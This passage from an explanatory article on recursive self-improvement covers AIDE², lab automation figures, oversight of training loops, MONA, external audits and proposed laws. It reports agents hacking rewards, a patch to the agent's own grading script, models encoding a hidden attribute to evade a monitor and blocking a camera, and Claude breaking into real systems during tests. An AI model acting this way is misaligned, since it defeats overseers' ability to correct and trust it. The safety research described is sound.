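which engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking and coding take half of each round and experiments take the other half. An agent that thinks and codes ten times as fast makes the round 1.8 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one would only double its speed. The agent can get past that limit only by learning more from each experiment or by making the experiments cheaper.

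### AIDE²

In September 2026, researchers at the company Weco AI published one of the fullest tests of such a loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets working code, a measurable goal and a fixed dollar budget. It writes new versions, runs them, sees a *public* score for each and decides what to work on next. When the money runs out, it submits one version, and the researchers compute a *private* score for it on data the agent never saw.

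The outer loop treats the research agent itself as the code to improve:

1. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works through a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering, several times each.
3. Its grade is the average of its private scores.
4. If that is the highest grade so far, the rewritten agent becomes the one to edit next.

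A trick that raises an agent's public score doesn't help it in the outer loop unless the trick also works on the private data. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't win by using more resources. People chose the tasks, so this loop, unlike self-play, does not shape its own curriculum.

The system ran for eight days without human help and produced 99 rewrites, for a total of 100 candidates including the starting agent. Seven of the rewrites raised the best grade, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

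The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, the second would have a ½ chance of beating the first, the third a ⅓ chance of beating both, and so on. That adds up to about four new records on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites survived. Srikanth and colleagues tested the best agents from step 47 and step 85, the last to set a record:

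| Benchmark | Work | Tasks and runs | Better of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 tasks, 10 runs each | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 tasks, 3 runs each | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Changes to real research code | 18 tasks, 3 runs each | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a physics-based weather model | 1 task, 3 runs | Step 47 |

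Both agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the step-85 agent also matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four. The weather result is the most surprising, since none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics. Both agents made the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods on every run, while the starting agent and the production agent found a comparable solution on one run at most, though this was only one task. The earlier agent did better than the later one on two of the benchmarks, so the last 38 steps didn't improve results on every benchmark.

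### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The step-85 agent divides its attempts among five broad strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites. It usually chooses a strategy with a rule that, like AlphaZero's search, favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution so far under a different strategy.

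The step-85 agent also keeps its prompts short by using a brief summary of its history, whereas the starting agent put its whole history into each prompt. The typical prompt became about one-seventh as long on MLE-Bench and about one-fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on a fixed budget.

One rule in the new code was supposed to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. They say the final agent is hard to interpret, and that they can't tell which of its parts produced the gains.

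Another change in the step-85 agent's code affected the grading. It stopped the private scoring script for one task from crashing when a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues regard this patch as a repair, and their description supports that. It may also have raised the agent's grade without making the agent a better researcher. The agent was therefore not fully separated from the script that graded it, and a less helpful patch might have affected the grading in the same way.

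Srikanth and colleagues separately measured reward hacking on a kind of task the loop had never used. Agents rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels in training three neural networks to see how much of the speed-up remained. The starting agent hacked the reward on 55% of the 38 combinations of kernel and network, the step-47 agent on 39%, and the final, step-85 agent on 32%. The production agent also hacked the reward on 39%, only three more combinations than the final agent.

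Hacking fell even though nobody had instructed the outer loop to reduce it. Selecting on private scores may have caused the drop, since an agent whose gains disappear on new data scores poorly. The final agent also adds a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data will determine the score, which may also have contributed. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test which change was responsible.

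### Was the improvement recursive?

Gemini 3 Flash powered every research agent and Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent throughout, so all the gains came from the harness. In the main run, each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited, but Weco's production agent did all the editing, rather than any of the improved agents.

Nothing in the run suggests that gains were getting easier to find. The loop accepted two of its first six rewrites and only five of the next 93. We would expect some slowdown, since the agent proposing the rewrites did not change.

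Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step in what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Each started from the same research agent and completed three runs of 50 steps. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, and the production agent took about 40. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, but a better test would have cost too much.

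The ignition test measures only the agent's skill as an improver, which is one of the two factors in r. It also compares the step-47 agent with a strong agent that people built, not with the agent it evolved from. AIDE² therefore shows that an automated loop can improve a research agent and that the gains carry over to new tasks, but it leaves r unknown.

An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, came closer to recursion in its design. Its agents rewrite their own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the 2025 system tests each rewrite on programming tasks instead. It keeps an archive of agents and lets many of them produce descendants, because a mediocre agent sometimes leads to a good one. The agents' score on the software benchmark SWE-bench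 rose from 20% to 50%. Srikanth and colleagues point out that this score is a proxy, since it measures skill at fixing software, which is assumed to make an agent good at improving agents. AIDE² grades its agents on AI research tasks directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine also left the underlying model frozen.

### How much research work the laboratories hand to AI

Staff at the leading laboratories use AI agents to build the next models, which is a larger version of the loop. Most of the figures the laboratories publish about this measure how much work the agents do.

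In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

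Claude wrote code changes faster than people could review them, so human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts when only one part of a job speeds up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400 a day. These figures measure inputs, and an agent can use a lot of time and money while achieving little.

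In October, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference, the running of finished models. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

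These records come from ordinary work, and the mix of tasks changes as the agents improve, so fixed tasks allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.

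*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the independent evaluation group METR, describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. An estimate of r would need this kind of gain from one model to the next, but the result comes from a single task with a clear score.

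Agents can also handle a whole project if somebody supplies the question and a way to score the results. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The work was scored by how much it closed the gap between the strong model's results under weak supervision and its results after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

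### Can AI choose the right experiments?

An agent that picks better experiments needs fewer of them, so experiment time would limit r less. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

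Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute the expert needs to reach a score ÷ compute the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

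The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no acceleration. Both trends can hold at once because research on a fixed problem tends to produce smaller gains over time. A slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score in half the time and then improve on it only a little.

All eight tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They also looked for original ideas, but found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 final submissions they classified or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions had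 none either, so the tasks may not have required any.

Judging which problems are worth working on seems to be harder for current models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for other human researchers was 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research based on papers up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models were good at anticipating broad directions but much worse at specific approaches. *IdeaTaste* uses the research community's choices as the standard, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score poorly.

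Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in the middle of a project. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

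### Has AI progress sped up?

Google DeepMind examined how quickly its models were improving. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October the laboratory found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index was rising as steadily as before, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

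At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps build its successors, which is a weaker condition than r ≥ 1.

The two statements could both be true. Suppose research becomes harder, so that the same effort yields 20% less, but AI makes researchers 25% more productive. Progress then stays on trend (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), though it would have slowed without AI. AI may therefore have contributed even if the index is steady. The explanations are harder to reconcile. In October the laboratory credited its above-trend model to compute and organisation, but a month later Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large part of the credit for recent gains. He may have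 had newer models in mind. The October finding deserves more weight than his interview remark because it rests on measurements.

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI describe earlier stages of the work than Google DeepMind's finding does, so they don't contradict it either. A laboratory can merge eight times as much code without improving its models any faster if compute, review or judgement is the bottleneck. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, and says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

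Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up across the industry. Anthropic notes that the length of software tasks that models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. But laboratories have also been adding chips and staff, and the trend doesn't show how much of the speedup is due to those additions and how much to AI assistance.

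Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, worked out how much AI would have to help for algorithmic progress to sustain itself. In Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of general capability has to raise effective research effort by 0.154 on a natural-log scale, or about 17%. From the speed-ups that laboratories report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate an actual effect of about 0.09, or 9%, which is below the threshold.

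Their estimate covers only the work that AI does in place of researchers, not better choices of experiment. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point adds ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151 to the natural log of effective compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if this also holds in the laboratories' own research, a fully automated laboratory would be above the threshold for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, which is also uncertain.

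They call this a naive extrapolation. It applies a trend from small tasks on a single chip to research on the largest models, and assumes that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

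## How people keep control of a training loop

Someone who reviews a training loop brings in information that the loop doesn't produce, such as that a chatbot has begun to flatter its users. They can notice that the reward no longer measures what the designers wanted, refuse a change, or stop the run. They also slow the loop, which has to wait for them.

A program can easily stop a training run when a metric crosses a set threshold, but judging whether that metric is still the right one to watch is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues point out that their own classification, which sorts systems by what they improve and who checks the change, takes the objective as given, so it can't be used to tell whether the objective is still the right one. They think the safety risks are greatest in systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" with nobody reviewing the result, and they found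 few published examples of such systems.

### How much of a loop can a team read?

The share of a loop's output that people can read is

(reviewers × rollouts each can read in a day) / (updates per day × rollouts per update)

Suppose ten people each read 100 rollouts a day, spending about five minutes on each. If the loop makes 500 updates a day from 512 rollouts each, the number R1-Zero used, it produces 256,000 rollouts a day. The team reads about 0.4% of them, or about two per update. Reflection's run produced about 3.6 million rollouts a day, of which the same team could read one in 3,600.

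A small random sample is enough to find common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share x of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. For the team's 1,000 rollouts, this gives:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Cases per day in the whole loop | Chance that the team sees one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,560 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 256 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 | 10% |
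| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 1% |

Rare behaviour matters because training can make it common. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.02. Over a day of 500 updates, the odds grow about 20,000-fold, so a hack that appeared in one rollout in 10,000 at the start would appear in about two-thirds of rollouts by the end. A team that reads each day's rollouts the next morning would discover the hack only after it had become common.

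At 50 updates a day, the same growth takes ten days, and the team can read 4% of the rollouts. The hack reaches one rollout in 1,000 during the third day, when the team has a good chance of seeing it and about a week to act. Slowing a loop therefore raises the share of rollouts that people read and gives them more time to respond. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

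Developers also use AI models to search more transcripts than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic discovered in August, while gathering material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

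Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 370 working years to read all 9.2 million, so automated reading was the only practical option. But the scan could flag only signs that someone had thought to look for, and Claude may miss the same things as the closely related models it was reviewing. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, long enough for a fast loop to make thousands of updates.

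### Protecting the score

Developers can keep a system from tampering with its evaluator by running the evaluator separately. They can also hide the test data, as AIDE² did with its private scores, so that the system can't tailor its work to the test.

A hidden test becomes less reliable the more often it is used to choose which version to keep. Suppose 100 versions of a system are equally good, and luck moves each one's hidden score by about a point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points above the true level, and a developer who picks that version will believe it is better than the rest. Developers therefore need separate tests to measure progress, like AIDE²'s four benchmarks.

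Monitors have a similar weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A simple scanner of outgoing code would probably catch it. But if training penalises whatever the scanner flags, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Penalising a model's reasoning similarly favours hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. A monitor is more trustworthy if its output isn't used in the reward. Developers can still make such a monitor unreliable if they keep adjusting the training until the warnings stop.

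### Testing, limiting and undoing updates

Developers can also control what the loop writes back to the model. Luo and colleagues' Settlement tested each update on independent text before keeping it, and Cursor tests each new version before releasing it.

Tests of this kind miss small losses. If two versions of a model each pass about 80% of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so an update that lowers the pass rate by 0.1 points will be accepted almost as often as a harmless one. At five updates a day, such losses would add up to 15 points in a month, though each version scored about as well as the one before. Comparing new versions with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

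The check also has to use information that the update can't corrupt. A commenter on Gordon Worley's post about closed-loop AI described a chatbot that researches facts and removes false statements from its own training data. If the research step accepts a false statement, the chatbot will start to filter out the true version, and the correction will never reach the model.

A limit on the size of each update, usually measured by KL divergence, gives people more time to notice a problem. An update with a divergence of 0.0002 nats can change the frequency of a behaviour that occurs half the time by at most one percentage point, but it can make a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts about 3.6 times as common. Like R1-Zero's drift penalty, a limit on each update doesn't limit how far the model can move over many updates.

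When these checks fail, developers can go back to saved weights, but they need to know which earlier version was sound. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was still too sycophantic, according to the company's chief executive. Restoring the weights also doesn't recall an email the model sent or change what users came to believe. Any other models trained on the bad version's output may have picked up its traits, so developers also need a record of which version produced which data.

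### MONA: approval for one step at a time

Some reward hacks take several steps, each of which looks harmless. A model might write weak tests and then a program that passes them. Changing the reward can stop this only if somebody notices it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to work even when nobody notices the hack.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action at step i according to

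rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where the r's are rewards and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later ones count. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The overseer considers an action's likely later effects when deciding whether to approve it, but training rewards the agent only for the immediate approval. That approval can't depend on what actually happens after the action. The agent can then learn a long plan only if the overseer understands why each step helps.

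Suppose the overseer checks only that each test is correct, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The agent's code earns 0.6 with the thorough tests and 1.0 with the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which gives 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step at 0.9 either way, so it gives the agent no reason to weaken the tests.

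Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Over ten runs of each method, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that it never saw. It had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction affected what it learned.

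In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without access to the nationality. It encoded the nationality in the tone of the summary. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's with more doubt, then used that difference to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities but kept the answers the same, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best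 score possible without the nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still encoded the information covertly. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

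In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could roughly double its reward by blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes. Agents that optimised over many steps did this, while MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it did well without cheating.

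### What MONA costs

Reward hacking returns when approval is based on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and using the resulting score as the approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable answer. Developers therefore can't automate approval just by running the rest of the task and scoring the outcome.

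MONA also can't stop a hack that takes only one step. In the coding experiment, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its next action. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can spot single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. MONA can still produce results better than any person's, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one, but it will nearly always earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.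 Farquhar and colleagues developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

The experiments were small, with two steps in each language-model task, so they don't show how much ability an agent that works for days would lose under MONA. The method also requires an overseer to judge a great many steps. Farquhar and colleagues allow an AI model to learn to predict the overseer's approval and judge steps at scale, but the agent can then exploit that model's errors within a single step.

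### Keeping a system predictive

A more drastic option is not to build an agent at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but pursues no goals in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both estimate the uncertainty of their outputs. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea.

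Such a system could help scientists directly, and it could also act as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Suppose the predictor gives one theory a 90% chance of being right and a rival theory 10%. The first puts the risk of harm from an action at 0.1%, and the second at 30%. The overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 3.1%

If the guardrail blocks anything above 1%, it blocks this action. A predictor that used only its favourite theory would let it through.

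One objection is that a predictor is less useful than an agent. It can forecast whether a repair to a program will work, but somebody else has to make the repair, and companies are paying for AI that does the whole job. Using the predictor as a guardrail for an agent partly solves this problem, because the agent does the work. But then the dangerous system exists, and people depend on the predictor to catch its mistakes. If the agent's training rewards it for getting past the guardrail, it may learn which harmful actions the guardrail misjudges.

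Another objection is that a predictor becomes an agent when people use it as one. A user can ask which action would most probably lead to a working program, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The predictor's weights never change, but the user and predictor together pursue a goal. If a developer then retrains the predictor on the attempts that succeeded, it starts to optimise for success, as Douglas and colleagues showed with their card player. Even without retraining on successes, its answers can change its future data, as in performative prediction. Keeping a system predictive therefore requires limits on how people use and retrain it, as well as on how they build it.

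### Should governments restrict closed loops?

Worley argues in a post that open-loop AI is less dangerous because it can't improve itself. It can carry out a plan, but someone else has to notice that the plan worked badly and change the system. This gives a person a chance to apply judgement. Worley compares a nuclear system that fires automatically with one that leaves the final decision to a human.

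Worley therefore suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. Worley presents this as a way to make runaway improvement less likely, not as a full solution, and guesses, without a calculation, that it would provide "perhaps" 20% more safety.

One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gets its safety mainly by crippling AI. Worley agreed with the point about crippling AI, but said that most AI safety policies reduce capability and that a government might choose to reduce it on purpose. The loss of capability may be smaller in some areas than the commenter implied. Chen and colleagues found that researchers have largely moved from models that criticise their own work unaided to models that use outside checks, with people auditing the results. They describe this as a retreat from autonomy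 that improved reliability.

Another commenter replied that industry has run closed-loop AI for decades. Since the mid-1990s, factories have used controllers with neural networks to estimate what is happening in a process and predict how it will respond to a change. Engineers limit how far and how fast such a controller can adjust anything. For example, it might be allowed to set a valve anywhere between 20% and 60% open, but move it by no more than two percentage points a minute. The commenter wanted any rules on human oversight to start from how control engineers solved these problems.

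This is a good argument against banning every system with feedback, which would cover ovens and self-driving cars. It is weaker as evidence about closed-loop training, because most such controllers follow a fixed rule, as an ordinary thermostat does. An engineer also knows what a valve does and which settings are safe, but nobody can list safe ranges for billions of weights. Limits on KL divergence use the idea of a maximum rate of change, but without a known safe region to stay inside.

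The moratorium's effect also depends on what counts as a human in the loop. If a person has to approve every update, it would stop nearly all current reinforcement learning, since a team may be able to read only two rollouts per update. If people only have to choose the tasks and approve the release, most developers already comply. An intermediate rule could require people to review a fixed share of rollouts and pause the loop when reviewers fall behind.

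### How well can outsiders check?

Someone has to check that companies follow any such rule. Anthropic has published its own risk assessments and let METR review them, which gives some evidence of what outsiders can find out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects them in all situations. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", and that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a safety classifier for chemical and biological risks.

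In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

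This kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve, which is the purpose of these loops. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. In November METR published work based on extensive non-public data. The additional access let METR question whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already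 crossed that threshold.

Readers can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR saw the full evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations.

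Outside reviewers can catch plain mistakes. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in its case that an earlier model couldn't automate research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk anyway, partly because so few people had answered it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

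Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses such ties, and shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

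METR has criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties don't silence it. Its lack of authority is a bigger problem, because METR can only publish its findings, while a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator. Cotra argues that even with a powerful regulator, auditors would have no standard to check compliance against, because nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model's good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught it to pass them.

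### Laws and voluntary limits

Some US politicians want to ban the most advanced training loops. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems that already exist. It also reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

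The narrower ban targets the loop instead of the level of ability, but it needs a definition that a court could apply. "AI that builds better AI" could cover Claude writing most of Anthropic's code, or AIDE² rewriting a research agent while both models stayed frozen. A ban that applied only when each gain made the next one larger would depend on the gain ratio r, which nobody has measured. The degree of human review might be easier to check. A law could forbid letting a system change its own weights, training code or evaluator without a named person's approval, but one person can't properly review hundreds of changes a day.

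Companies have also made voluntary commitments, including a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators, but a company can change its own promises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

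OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that laboratories make such promises together. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

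Laboratories can easily calculate perplexity on any agreed text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is simple to game. For example, a laboratory could mix a model's probabilities equally with random guessing. This would roughly double the model's perplexity without changing its top prediction, and the laboratory could remove the mixture after the test.

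Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining lowers perplexity directly, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would therefore mainly restrict open-loop training and leave laboratories free to expand closed-loop training.
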